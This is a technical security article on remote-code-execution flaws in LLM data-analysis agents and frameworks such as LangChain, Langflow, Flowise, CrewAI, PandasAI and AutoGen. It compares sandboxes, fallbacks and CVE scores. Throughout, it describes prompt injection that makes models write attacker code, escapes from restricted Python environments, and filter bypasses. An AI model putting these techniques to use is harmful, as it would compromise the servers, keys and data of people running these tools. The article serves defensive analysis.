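LangChain's maintainers did not regard the interpreter itself as a vulnerability. NewReleases' *Release langchain-experimental==0.0.61* lists a second pull request about the REPL, Yurtsev and Friis's *Remove Python REPL from community*, which deleted `PythonREPL` from `langchain_community`, the package for integrations with other products. Yurtsev and Friis described the class as "not a bug in the code or an actual security risk" and said that it behaved as expected. They removed it to satisfy security policies that check only whether `exec` is present. The error that replaced the class gives developers the import line for the copy in `langchain_experimental`.

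The two pull requests are consistent if the maintainers thought the danger lay in how people used the interpreter. On that view, the library should make sure developers know about the interpreter so that they can take precautions. The flag does this, but it doesn't protect visitors to a web page whose developer knew about the interpreter and took no precautions.

### The package in 2026

LangChain has since stopped maintaining the package. In the description of version 0.4.1, released on 11 December 2025, LangChain (2025) warns that parts of the code may be dangerous without a sandbox and that a missing security notice does not mean a component is safe. For version 0.4.2, LangChain added that the package "is being sunset". Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source software, lists the repository as archived, with the last change on 22 May 2026.

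The same service counted 2.5 million downloads of the package in one month around that time. This suggests that many programs still depended on a package whose flaws its maintainers no longer planned to fix. Ecosyste.ms also lists 51 other packages that depend on it. The download figure doesn't measure the number of users or exposed applications, because automated builds download packages repeatedly and `langchain_experimental` contains much besides the data agents.

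LangChain had for a time offered its own sandbox, `langchain-sandbox`, which ran Python compiled to WebAssembly. It did not need Docker, but each run took a few seconds to start. It also lacked file access, which seriously limited agents that answer questions about files. LangChain archived the project on 14 January 2026 and now recommends running code through sandbox services or the model providers' interfaces. In May, LangChain (2026) made its commercial service, LangSmith Sandboxes, generally available and connected it to Deep Agents, its newer library for building agents.

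Instead of using a flag, the documentation for LangChain's *deepagents 0.7.1* states that an agent can do anything its tools allow, and tells developers to enforce limits in the tools or the sandbox rather than relying on the model to stay within them. For a data-analysis agent, the interpreter should therefore run in an environment that contains little besides the table. This takes more work than the earlier changes, which needed a new import or one extra argument, because the application has to send the table to the sandbox and collect the result.

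Developers who upgrade an old program may not find this advice. `langchain_classic`, the package that preserves LangChain's older interfaces, still contains the error message from the 2023 move. Supermodel Tools' *_import_python_tool_python_repl_tool()* reproduces the source code, in which a program that requests the Python REPL tool gets a message recommending a sandbox and directing developers to `langchain_experimental`.

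## When a product built on the library turns the setting on

LangChain's opt-in works only if the person who reads the error can also decide how the agent will be used. This is often not the case with a wrapper, which is a product or library that calls another library and chooses its settings for the user. The wrapper's developer can get past the error by writing `allow_dangerous_code=True` into the product's source, and then nobody who installs the product will see the error. The developer in *GPT LangChain experimental agent* had to read about the interpreter before the agent would start, but a wrapper's users get a working agent with no message, even though the generated code can reach their server, keys and files.

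### Langflow's CSV Agent node

Langflow is a visual builder. Users drag components, also called nodes, onto a canvas and connect them into a "flow". A flow that answers questions about a CSV file can consist of a chat input, a CSV Agent node and a chat output, plus a language model and the path of the file. Inside the node, Langflow calls LangChain's `create_csv_agent`. OSV's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026) reproduces the options that Langflow passed to it:

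```python
agent_kwargs = {
    "verbose": self.verbose,
    "allow_dangerous_code": True,
}
```

Langflow read `verbose` from the node's settings but hard-coded the flag, so users could choose whether to log the agent's steps but not whether the agent could run Python. According to OSV, Langflow had no interface switch or environment variable to turn off Python execution.

The flaw affected every version through 1.8.0rc2, a release candidate. OSV does not specify which version introduced it, so its list of affected releases goes back to 0.0.31. The earliest of these probably predate LangChain's flag, but their users were no safer because the agents did not yet require an opt-in.

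Langflow's own documentation gave users little reason to suspect that the CSV Agent could run code. The pre-fix version of its *LangChain* page lists four parameters for the agent (the model, the file path, the type of agent and the resulting agent) and does not mention running code. The page links to LangChain's documentation, so a reader who followed the link might have found the warning there.

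Langflow's *Conversational CSV Interface*, a template built around the same node, promotes the node as a way for "non-technical users" to analyse data without SQL or pandas. The page mentions a Python interpreter only when describing a different design, in which an agent works on a data frame. The suggested uses include analysing support tickets, employee surveys and pay data. Attackers can easily hide an indirect prompt injection in a support ticket, and they have reason to steal pay data.

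### What version 1.8.0 changed

The CVE record appeared on 26 February 2026, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* (2026) lists 1.8.0 as the fixed version. Langflow's *What's Changed* includes the fix as pull request 11762, "default remote code execution in CSV agent", among the changes between the second and third release candidates.

The fix apparently replaced the hard-coded flag with a setting that is off by default. SecurityV0 (2026), a security company's report, describes the flag's removal. VPN Central's *Langflow's AI CSV Agent Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution Attacks* adds that version 1.8.0 no longer enables dangerous code execution by default. The title of a copied GitHub page, imfht's *LangChain CSV Agent RCE Fix*, refers to a new `allow_dangerous_code` parameter. All three are secondary sources, but they agree with the advisory's recommendation to set the flag to `False`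 or remove it, and to add a switch if users need the feature.

When the flag is `False`, LangChain's function stops with an error, so Langflow gets no agent, not even a more limited one that answers questions without Python. Removing the argument has the same effect because LangChain's own default is `False`. The advisory describes the flag differently, as making LangChain add the Python tool to the agent. A safe default for this node would keep it from running until someone accepts the risk.

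Whoever builds the flow now decides whether to turn the setting on, which is an improvement because they can know who will use the flow. But the builder may also be one of the non-technical users in Langflow's template, unable to judge whether the server is isolated. Once they turn the setting on, the generated code has the same authority as in version 1.7, and the people who later chat with the flow still see no warning.

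The change was easy to miss. Langflow's release notes for 1.8 describe two breaking changes, one to the package's dependencies and one to the Docker image, but the change to the CSV Agent appears only in the full changelog. On 17 May 2026, GitLab's entry for the vulnerability still stated that no solution was available, as its entry for LangChain's maths chain had.

### Flows built before the upgrade

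Upgrading Langflow does not update the nodes in existing flows. According to *组件概述*, the component guide in a Chinese-language copy of Langflow's documentation, adding a component to a flow creates a detached copy that keeps its version and state after a server upgrade. A CSV Agent node from version 1.7 would therefore still pass `True` to LangChain on a server running 1.8.0 until someone updated the node.

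Langflow notifies users of outdated components when they edit a flow, but a finished flow may run for months without anyone opening it in the editor. A vulnerability scanner is unlikely to help, because the CVE record covers versions below 1.8.0 and most scanners compare version numbers, so they would report the upgraded server as fixed.

Updating the node probably stops the flow from working until someone turns on the new setting. This leaves the flow's owner with the same choice as the LangChain developers whose programs broke in June 2024.

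Langflow's current documentation also covers running flows outside the visual editor, through a program called LFX. It recommends running `lfx upgrade` if a flow comes from a different minor version, since its components may have changed.

### Exploits and reported attacks

The exploit tracker EIP lists three public exploits for the flaw, two of which it had analysed by 7 March 2026. The third is a module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made exploits. Rapid7, which maintains Metasploit, has a page for the module.

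Evidence of real attacks is much weaker. GCVE's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026) reproduces an assessment that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made on 26 February, the day the record appeared. The agency listed exploitation as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept existed but the agency knew of no attacks. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU127533 Code Injection in Langflow* (2026), a database entry from 24 April, marks the flaw as exploited in the wild but gives no incident or source. The entry is dated one day after EIP's analysis of the Metasploit module, so the label may reflect the publication of an exploit rather than an attack.

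Later research does not support the label. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, lists 12 Langflow vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, with entries up to 11 August 2026. CVE-2026-27966 is not among them. VulnCheck runs vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys, and the researchers recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three other flaws. One attacker collected credentials from the server, and another used the server to mine cryptocurrency.

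The CSV Agent's absence from the list does not prove that nobody has tried to attack it, because a decoy would record such an attack only if it offered a flow with that node and a working model. But attackers also had easier options. One of the flaws they used, CVE-2025-3248, let them run code by sending a web request, without needing an account or having to manipulate a model.

GCVE also shows the Exploit Prediction Scoring System's estimate of the probability that a vulnerability will be attacked in the next 30 days. On 4 November 2026 the estimate for the CSV Agent flaw was 35 per cent, higher than for about 98 per cent of scored vulnerabilities.

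### One interpreter, two severity scores

CVE-2024-38459, the record about LangChain's missing opt-in, has a score of 7.8, and Langflow's record has 9.8. Both concern the same LangChain tool and the same `exec` call. CVSS 3.1 calculates such scores from two parts, exploitability and impact. To get exploitability, it assigns a number to each of four ratings and multiplies them:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

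| Rating | LangChain, CVE-2024-38459 | Langflow, CVE-2026-27966 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local, 0.55 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction | Required, 0.62 | None, 0.85 |
| Exploitability | 1.83 | 3.89 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Score | 7.8 | 9.8 |

Impact is the same in both columns because both records rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. Each high rating counts as 0.56, so impact is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³), or 5.87. CVSS adds impact to exploitability and rounds up to one decimal place, so 7.71 becomes 7.8 and 9.76 becomes 9.8.

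The two scores differ only because of how the software is deployed. LangChain is a library and does not listen on a network, so its record assumes a local attack that requires some user action. Langflow is a server with a chat box, so its record assumes a network attack that requires none. Changing only the attack vector from local to network would raise LangChain's score to 8.8, and removing the need for user action accounts for the rest of the difference.

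The Langflow flaw matters most where visitors can chat with a flow but cannot edit it. Reiter and colleagues describe a shareable playground where outsiders can chat with a flow without an API key, and Langflow's rating of no privileges is accurate there. By default, Langflow also logs everyone who opens the visual editor in as a superuser. But anyone with access to the editor can already change a component's Python code, so the CSV Agent gives them little they did not already have.

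CVSS has no metric for the model's behaviour, although models may differ in whether they write the attacker's code. The closest metric is attack complexity, which should be rated low only if an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly. Rating attack complexity as high, as in Vanna's record, would lower Langflow's score to 8.1.

The Metasploit module connects the flow to a model server that the attacker controls, so the attack does not depend on how the victim's model responds. According to EIP, however, the module also needs a valid Langflow API key. The score would be 8.8 for an attacker with an ordinary account. The 9.8 score applies to a public flow whose model reliably follows the attacker's instructions.

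The score also applies to Langflow as a product, whether or not a particular server has a flow with a CSV Agent. An operator can check for such a flow in a few minutes, and the result is a better guide to the immediate risk than the difference between scores of 8.1 and 9.8.

### Flowise's CSV Agent

Flowise, another drag-and-drop builder, had a similar vulnerability in a node of the same name. Flowise wrote its own code for the node, which ran the model's Python as part of its normal operation and had no flag to turn this on or off. Flowise's documentation describes the node as an "Agent used to answer queries on CSV data" and marks the page as a work in progress.

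GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) describes the steps. The node extracts the file's column names and types, puts them into a prompt with the visitor's question, and asks the model for pandas code only. Flowise then checks the reply against a list of forbidden patterns and runs it in Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a JavaScript program. An attacker who could send questions to the flow could, without logging in, get code past the check and run commands on the server. The score is again 9.8, and Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.0.

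The Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for collecting vulnerability reports, found the flaw. GitLab's copy of its report attributes the flaw to the lack of a proper sandbox, while Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it to insufficient cleaning of the text that goes into the prompt. As with Vanna's two records, the descriptions suggest different fixes. Of the two, only a sandbox would limit malicious code that the model had already written.

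Even after the first fix, a prompt injection could get past the check in version 3.1.1 and reach an unsandboxed Pyodide, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), published on 4 August.

A third vulnerability in the node, CVE-2026-69264, did not involve the model. According to Rapid7, Flowise inserted part of the node's file setting directly into a Python script of its own, and neither of its two checks covered that script. A user with permission to edit flows could put code in the setting, and any visitor's request would then run it on the server. INCIBE scores this flaw 9.4 under CVSS 4.0.

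Flowise fixed the third flaw in version 3.1.3. One code change appears to have addressed that flaw and the prompt injection, since INCIBE's record and Zero Day Initiative's 9 September advisory, *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), both link to it.

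## Isolation that is optional or falls back to something weaker

In Flowise, hostile code that got past the check ran without a sandbox. CrewAI, AutoGen and PandasAI have all offered a Docker container for generated code, which limits the damage even when the model has written exactly what an attacker wanted. But the library may not use the container if the developer left out an argument or if Docker isn't running on the server.

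When a library cannot use the container, it can return an error (fail closed) or run the code somewhere less protected (fail open). Suppose Docker is down and a user asks how many rows `titanic.csv` has. A library that fails open runs `len(df)` and returns 891, the same number the container would have produced. Nearly all generated code is as harmless as this, so the fallback seems to work, and nobody can tell from the answer that the container is missing.

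### CrewAI's fallback

CrewAI's `allow_code_execution` setting gave an agent the Code Interpreter Tool, which could run Python in three places. CrewAI's *Code Interpreter* recommends running the code in a Docker container. If the tool could not reach Docker "for any reason", it used a restricted Python environment inside the application's process, which CrewAI called the sandbox. With `unsafe_mode=True`, it ran the code directly on the machine with no restrictions. `unsafe_mode` defaulted to `False`, which ruled out the unrestricted mode but did not guarantee a container.

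The tool checked whether Docker was available at the start of each execution. If it was, the tool created a container, installed any libraries the agent had requested, ran the code and removed the container. Otherwise it passed the code to `SandboxPython`, the restricted environment, which blocked imports of modules on a list called `BLOCKED_MODULES`. The list omitted `ctypes`, a standard Python module for calling functions in compiled C libraries. `SandboxPython`'s limits on Python code did not apply to those functions, so an attacker could use them to escape the sandbox and act with the application's full permissions.

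Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found the problem and reported it through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) lists two identifiers for it. CVE-2026-2275 covers the escape through C functions. CVE-2026-2287 covers the fallback itself. According to its description, CrewAI "does not properly check that Docker is still running". CrewAI replied that the tool did check every time. Both accounts can be true, because the tool used the check only to decide where to run the code, not whether to run it. Blocking `ctypes` would fix the first flaw, but the second would remain until the tool refused to run without Docker.

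INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) gives the escape a score of 9.6, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026) gives the fallback 9.8. CVSS scores assume that the software is in its vulnerable configuration, so these describe a server where Docker is unavailable. Developers may not notice that this describes their own server, because a program can use the container throughout testing on a laptop and then fall back in production. This is especially likely if the application runs in a container, where it normally has no access to Docker unless the operator arranges it.

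#### The chain of attack

The attack starts with a direct or indirect prompt injection that makes the model write the attacker's Python code. When the tool fails to reach Docker, the code runs in the restricted environment instead and escapes from it. CERT/CC describes two more flaws that an attacker could combine with this attack. CVE-2026-2285 let an attacker read files on the server through a JSON-loading tool. CVE-2026-2286 allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach.

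An attacker who has already escaped the sandbox hardly needs either of these, since ordinary Python can read files and send requests. They are more useful when Docker is working, because the JSON loader and the search tools run outside the code tool's container. CERT/CC also lists a sandbox bypass for machines that use Docker, but does not explain how an attacker would trigger the fallback while Docker is running.

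CrewAI wrote that Docker ensured safety regardless of what the code contained, but warned on the same page that the container could access the current working directory, including any sensitive files there. Many developers keep a project's access keys in a file in that directory. Installing libraries normally requires a network connection, so hostile code in the container could probably have sent those keys to an outsider.

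### What CrewAI did about it

CERT/CC notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026 and published its note on 30 March. CrewAI acknowledged that the list of blocked modules was incomplete, but pointed out that its documentation described the fallback and that users who needed strict isolation "should ensure Docker is available".

The documentation described the fallback but called the restricted environment "very limited, with strict restrictions", so a careful reader would have known that code might run outside Docker but not that it could escape the restricted environment. Developers also had no way to forbid the fallback, because the tool's four documented parameters covered only the container's build file, the address of the Docker service, the image name and unsafe mode. A developer could check for Docker before calling the tool, but Docker could still stop before the tool made its own check.

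CrewAI accepted part of this criticism. It told CERT/CC that users might expect Docker isolation throughout a deployment and that the "silent fallback" could leave code less isolated than they expected. The tool did log its choice to standard output, where someone running the program in a terminal would see it but a visitor to a web page would not. CrewAI first planned to add `ctypes` and related modules to the blocked list, consider an option to fail closed, and improve the warnings and documentation. Extending the list would have kept an approach that attackers have repeatedly found ways around.

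CrewAI's *Changelog* shows that the developers had already worked on the escape. A release candidate from 15 March includes the entry "Resolve code interpreter sandbox escape issue", without further detail. In a note published two weeks later, CERT/CC still described blocking `ctypes` as a plan for an upcoming release and warned that no complete patch was available.

Eight days after the note, on 7 April, CrewAI released version 1.14.0, which removed the Code Interpreter Tool and deprecated the parameters for code execution. This went further than any change it had announced. The changelog lists no option to fail closed in the releases between the note and the removal. On 25 April, version 1.14.3 added tools for E2B and Daytona, two services that run code in hosted sandboxes. In a statement to CERT/CC dated 20 May, CrewAI confirmed the removal, recommended external sandboxes, and reported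 that current releases fixed all four vulnerabilities.

Removing the tool also removed the container, so developers who had used Docker correctly had to find a replacement. If they choose a hosted service, a data-analysis agent normally has to send the table to another company. But the application no longer contains CrewAI's own interpreter, so if the service goes down, the analysis should stop instead of running in the application's process.

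Applications that stay on an older version keep the fallback. CrewAI's page for the tool now opens with a deprecation notice, but the old instructions are still below it, including an example that sets `allow_code_execution=True`. CrewAI does not explain there how current versions handle this setting.

### PandasAI's optional sandbox

CrewAI's tool tried to use a container by default, whereas PandasAI runs generated code in the application's own process unless the developer supplies a sandbox.

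In February 2025, CERT/CC published note VU#148244 on CVE-2024-12366, a vulnerability in PandasAI that NVIDIA's AI Red Team had reported. PandasAI 2.4.3 and earlier ran model-generated Python in the library's own process. The library had protections, including import restrictions and allowlists, but the researchers showed that they could bypass them. An attacker with access to the chat prompt could therefore run any Python with the application's privileges. CERT/CC attributed the vulnerability to the library's implicit trust in generated code.

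SinaptikAI, the company that develops PandasAI, responded with a three-level security setting. "Standard" was the default, "Advanced" was for environments with stricter requirements, and "None" turned the security features off. CERT/CC's summary of the levels does not mention where the code runs. A developer reading it could tell that Advanced was stricter than Standard, but not whether hostile code could still read an access key under either level.

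The company also released a Docker sandbox, which does change where the code runs. ArslanSaleem proposed the code on 14 January in *feat(sandbox): adding docker sandbox* (2025), and the project merged it two weeks before CERT/CC's note. NVD's *CVE-2024-12366 Detail* (2025) gives no severity score for the vulnerability and lists it as awaiting analysis, so security teams that prioritize fixes by NVD score could easily have overlooked it.

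#### Version 3

Version 3 does not isolate code unless the developer asks for it. According to PandasAI, the developer has to install a separate package called `pandasai-docker`, make sure Docker is running, create and start a `DockerSandbox`, and pass it to the library along with the question:

```python
sandbox = DockerSandbox()
sandbox.start()
result = pai.chat("plot total heart patients by gender", df, sandbox=sandbox)
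```

The last argument, `sandbox=sandbox`, is easy to forget, and leaving it out has no visible effect. YLChen-007, in *Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor*, quotes the library's source code, in which `sandbox` defaults to `None`. In that case, the agent passes the model's code to `exec` in its own process. A developer who started the container but left out the argument would get the same chart while the container went unused.

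YLChen-007 also reports that version 3 dropped the earlier import checks as part of the move to Docker. If so, developers who upgraded from version 2 without adopting the sandbox had less protection than before. NVIDIA's researchers had shown that attackers could bypass the old checks, but they would still have stopped some careless or simple attacks.

This default received its own CVE identifier in March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) covers PandasAI up to version 3.0.0 and notes that the vendor did not respond to the report. YLChen-007 rated the flaw critical, while INCIBE lists scores of 7.3 under CVSS 3 and 5.5 (medium) under CVSS 4.0. The demonstration used a test server that reproduced the relevant part of the library, and the hostile message already contained the Python to run. It is good evidence of what happens to code once it reaches the executor, but it gives little indication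 of how easily an attacker could get a model to write that code.

PandasAI strongly recommends the sandbox for production use, sensitive data, systems shared by several customers and applications that take input from untrusted users. Few uses fall outside this list, apart from a developer's own experiments with harmless data. The company sells further layers of isolation under an enterprise licence.

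### AutoGen's move to Docker

Microsoft changed a similar default in AutoGen a year before CERT/CC's note on PandasAI. AutoGen's `UserProxyAgent` runs code that other agents have written, and it did so by default. Until January 2024, the code ran wherever AutoGen was running, which could be directly on the developer's machine. Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024) announced that version 0.2.8 would set `use_docker` to `True` by default. AutoGen would then start a container for the code and shut it down afterwards.

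Microsoft called this a breaking change. Its example program asks for a chart of Nvidia's and Tesla's share prices since the start of the year. On a laptop without Docker, the earlier version would have run the generated code locally, while version 0.2.8 stops with an error. The program does not mention `use_docker`, so developers who had never considered where the code would run also got the error. Microsoft wrote that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk.

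Developers could resolve the error by starting Docker. They could also make the code run locally again by setting `use_docker` to `False` for one agent, or the environment variable `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER` to `False` for all of them. Setting `code_execution_config` to `False` turned off code execution for an agent.

LangChain's required opt-in, five months later, also broke existing programs, but setting the flag to repair them did not make them safer. With AutoGen, developers who followed the error message and started Docker made their programs safer. Developers could still run code locally, but they had to choose that explicitly. Microsoft gives no figures for how many people started Docker and how many turned the requirement off.

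The new default had two gaps. If AutoGen was already running in a container, it ran generated code there instead of starting a second one, so that code shared a container with the application and its keys. The environment variable could also turn off isolation for every agent without changing the source code, so someone reviewing the program might not notice.

### AutoGen after the redesign

Microsoft later redesigned AutoGen, and part of the new version fails open. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors*, the function `create_default_code_executor` tries to create a container-based executor if Docker responds. If Docker does not respond, or if creating that executor causes any error, the function issues a warning and returns an executor that runs code on the local machine.

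This fallback is easier to notice than CrewAI's because the warning describes it and recommends installing Docker. But the program keeps running, and on a server the warning usually ends up in a log. The local executor lacks even the restricted Python environment that CrewAI used. Praxen's *AutoGen Code Execution Subsystem Analysis Report* (2026), an automated scan of the code, found the fallback still there on 29 May 2026. Developers can avoid it by creating the Docker executor directly instead of calling this function.

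Microsoft Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, has an optional package that runs generated code in Hyperlight, a sandbox based on small virtual machines. According to Microsoft, if the sandbox is not yet available for the developer's platform, `execute_code` fails when it tries to create one, so at least in that case the package does not fall back to weaker isolation.

In AG2, a separate continuation of AutoGen by some of its original developers, the developer has to specify an environment for running code, such as a Docker container or a hosted service. AG2's *Code Execution* states that its `SandboxCodeTool` "has no default backend", so forgetting to specify one cannot lead to local execution, as it can in PandasAI. AG2's Docker environment also has no network access by default and a memory limit of 512 megabytes. A developer can write a custom environment that runs code locally, but that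 takes deliberate work.

### When isolation is unavailable

The table shows what happens when a program asks for isolation, or the library prefers it by default, and the library cannot provide it.

| Library | How the program gets isolation | If isolation is unavailable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, Code Interpreter Tool (removed in version 1.14.0) | Default, unless `unsafe_mode=True` | Code runs in a restricted Python environment in the application's process | Fails open |
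| PandasAI, version 3 | Developer passes a `sandbox` | Not documented; the agent code that YLChen-007 quotes has no fallback to `exec` once it has a sandbox | Probably fails closed |
| AutoGen, version 0.2.8 | Default, `use_docker=True` | Error | Fails closed |
| AutoGen after the redesign, default executor | Default if Docker responds | Code runs on the local machine, with a warning | Fails open |
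| Microsoft Agent Framework, Hyperlight package | Developer installs and uses the package | `execute_code` fails if the platform has no sandbox backend | Fails closed |
| AG2, `SandboxCodeTool` | Developer must supply an environment | No default backend to fall back to; behaviour when Docker stops is not documented | Fails closed if the environment is missing |

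## Filtering or restricting code inside the Python process

An in-process filter inspects or restricts generated code, but the code still runs in the application's own Python process. The restricted environment that CrewAI's tool used when it could not reach Docker was one such filter, and LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI have also used them. These filters need no Docker or hosted service, and the application does not have to copy the table anywhere. But code that gets past a filter can reach the same files, keys and network as unchecked code.

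### What each technique checks

The simplest filter searches the text of the code for forbidden words or characters. It cannot tell code from data, so a search for `exec` would also reject harmless code that uses a column called `executive_pay`. A filter can avoid this by inspecting the syntax tree that Python builds before running a program. The tree has a node for each call, import or assignment, so the filter can look for calls to `exec` and ignore the same letters in a column name.

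Other techniques limit what the code can use. A developer can run the code without Python's built-in functions, so that a name like `open` is undefined, or allow only imports on an approved list. The most ambitious approach is to write a new interpreter that walks the code's syntax tree one operation at a time and supports only part of Python.

| Technique | What it checks or removes | When | What stays reachable |
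|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for forbidden words | Characters in the text of the code | Before the code runs | Anything the code can express in other characters |
| Inspecting the syntax tree | Names, calls and imports | Before the code runs | Functions missing from the list, and objects the code obtains only while running |
| Removing built-in functions | Names such as `open` | When the code starts | Objects linked to the values the code still has |
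| Permitting only listed imports | Names of modules | Before the code runs, or at each import | Everything the permitted modules can do or lead to |
| Interpreting a subset of Python | Each operation | While the code runs | Whatever a permitted function does once the code calls it |

### Why Python is hard to restrict

Nearly everything in Python is an object with links to other objects. A number links to its class, a class to related classes, and a function to the names available where it was defined. Code that starts from a harmless value can follow these links to something the filter was supposed to withhold. *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, 2024) shows this in LoLLMs, an interface for language models. The LoLLMs calculator removed the built-in functions and allowed only names from the `math` module, but an attacker could still use it to run commands on the server (CVE-2024-6982).

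A filter cannot block all attribute access, because ordinary code depends on it. Even `df.mean()` accesses an attribute of the table, its `mean` method. A filter can block the double-underscore names that Python reserves for internal attributes, such as `__class__`, but its developer has to know all the dangerous ones, and a check made before the code runs cannot show which objects the code will be using.

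Generated code may also get around a filter through a permitted library. For example, pandas can read and write files, and it loads other modules that the code may be able to reach without importing them itself. A filter for a general calculator can exclude pandas, but a data-analysis agent usually needs it.

### PALChain's repairs

LangChain's `PALChain` has the model write a Python function called `solution` and runs it to get the answer. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258*, published on 3 July 2023, describes how an attacker could run arbitrary code through the chain's use of `exec`. GitLab gives the vulnerability a score of 9.8 and lists version 0.0.247 of the main package as the fix. The copy in `langchain_experimental` has a validator that inspects the code's syntax tree.

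In the source code for version 0.3, LangChain's validator parses the generated code and rejects anything that is not valid Python. For maths problems, it also requires a function called `solution`. By default, it rejects import statements, calls to six named functions (including `exec` and `eval`) and any use of nine internal attributes. If the code passes, the chain runs it in a Python REPL with a ten-second time limit.

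`open` is not one of the six functions, so with the default settings, code that reads or overwrites the application's files passes the validator without any disguise. The list covers ways of running further code, so it would not have protected an access key stored in a file even if nobody had found a bypass.

Researchers found bypasses. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (9 October 2023) concerns Python's import mechanism, which the first fix had left open. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (February 2024) names eight internal attributes that the second fix had not prohibited. A third fix added all eight to the validator's list, and LangChain's commit message describes it as blocking "some ways" to trigger the problem.

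LangChain's developers had not expected the validator to be enough. On 29 August 2023, six weeks before the second vulnerability became public, Gruevski (2023) wrote in *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* that sandboxing Python was well known to be very hard and that LangChain's mitigations did not replace a proper sandbox. Gruevski added that the sandbox had to be outside the Python process, so the library's users were responsible for it.

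LangChain's description of the class now includes a similar warning that the guardrails "will not deter sophisticated attackers". Repairing the validator was still reasonable because each repair stopped attacks that had previously worked. But vulnerability databases could then list a version as fixed, and a developer who saw only that version number would not have learned that LangChain itself did not rely on the check. Developers who try to load the chain from the main package do get an error message that describes it as "not appropriate for production usage", according to the source code reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *_load_pal_chain()*.

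#### Which versions contain the repairs

The databases differ on this, largely because their entries mix version numbers from two separately numbered packages. GitLab's description of the October vulnerability refers to LangChain before 0.0.306, a version number from the main package. The same entry lists `langchain_experimental` up to 0.0.14 as affected, with no solution available. A fix did exist, since the third vulnerability bypasses it, and it probably arrived in the release after 0.0.14.

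For the third vulnerability, GitLab gives 0.0.52 as the first safe version of `langchain_experimental`, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) gives 0.1.8 for the same package. GitLab's number is correct, because the commit history shows that the fix came after release 0.0.51, and 0.1.8 is the matching release of the main package. A scanner using INCIBE's number would still have reported version 0.0.61 as vulnerable four months after the fix.

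### Filters around expression evaluators

LangChain's maths chain evaluates expressions with numexpr, which was found to pass its input to Python's `eval`. Numexpr's developers then added a filter that screens the input text before it reaches `eval`. GCVE lists the release with this filter, 2.8.5, as the fix for CVE-2023-39631.

NumExpr's filter rejects double underscores, colons and semicolons, and bans almost all use of a dot to access an object's attributes, according to the library's *Release Notes*. The developers added it because many projects seemed to be using the library on user input. Arithmetic needs very little punctuation, so this filter can be much stricter than one for general Python, where banning the dot would rule out nearly every line of pandas code.

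numexpr's filter blocked some legitimate input, including numbers in scientific notation, which may contain a dot followed by digits and a letter. Version 2.8.6 relaxed the filter and let operators turn it off by setting the environment variable `NUMEXPR_SANITIZE` to 0. In September 2023, *ANN* (Alted, 2023) announced version 2.8.7, which relaxed the rules again because the filter had caused failures in pandas and other projects that use numexpr. An operator who had turned the filter off to get pandas working would also have removed the default protection from a maths chain in the same process.

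#### LlamaIndex

LlamaIndex's `safe_eval`, the function behind its pandas query engine, also needed a second fix. NVD's *CVE-2024-3098 Detail* (2024) describes a prompt injection that bypassed the function's restrictions on methods and ran arbitrary code, demonstrated by creating a file. The attack got around the fix for an earlier vulnerability, CVE-2023-39662. Mend.io's *CVE-2024-3098* (2024) lists versions of `llama-index-core` from 0.9.41 as affected and 0.10.24 as fixed. The name `safe_eval` could easily lead developers to assume that the function is safe.

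#### Langroid

Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models, had two agents that passed model-written expressions to the pandas `eval` function. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) covers `TableChatAgent`, which answers questions about tables, and warns that untrusted users could inject code if they can reach the agent, as in a public application. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) covers `LanceDocChatAgent`, where the dangerous expression came from the calculation field of a query plan.

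Langroid patched both agents in version 0.53.15, in May 2025. For the second agent, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) describes a filter, on by default, that addresses "the most common attack vectors", and new warnings in the documentation. The word "fixed" in a vulnerability database suggests more complete protection than this.

The filter for `TableChatAgent` was bypassed in February 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-25481 Detail* gives two causes. A value-checking function returned `False` for invalid input instead of raising an error, so the filter failed open. The filter also left some of Python's internal attributes accessible. An attacker could start from a data frame's permitted methods, follow these attributes to Python's built-in `eval`, and run any code.

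Langroid fixed this in version 0.59.32. The first cause was an ordinary programming mistake, which a test with invalid input might have caught. The second is harder to rule out because every permitted method returns an object with its own links. NVD's page shows a CVSS 4.0 severity score of 9.4, higher than the 8.1 that INCIBE lists for the `LanceDocChatAgent` flaw under the same system.

### The smolagents interpreter

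Hugging Face tried a more thorough approach in smolagents. Its `LocalPythonExecutor` runs the generated code itself instead of passing it to Python's normal interpreter. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, written for version 1.13.0, the executor goes through the syntax tree one operation at a time and raises an error at anything its developers have not defined. It allows a short list of standard modules, such as `math` and `datetime`, and stops a `while` loop after a million iterations. In that version, agents used this executor by default, inside the developer's own environment.

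The executor can also check objects that appear only at runtime. Hugging Face announced that the executor inspects every value an operation returns, allowing numbers, strings and lists but blocking dangerous functions and modules. This addresses the links between objects, which a check before the code runs can miss.

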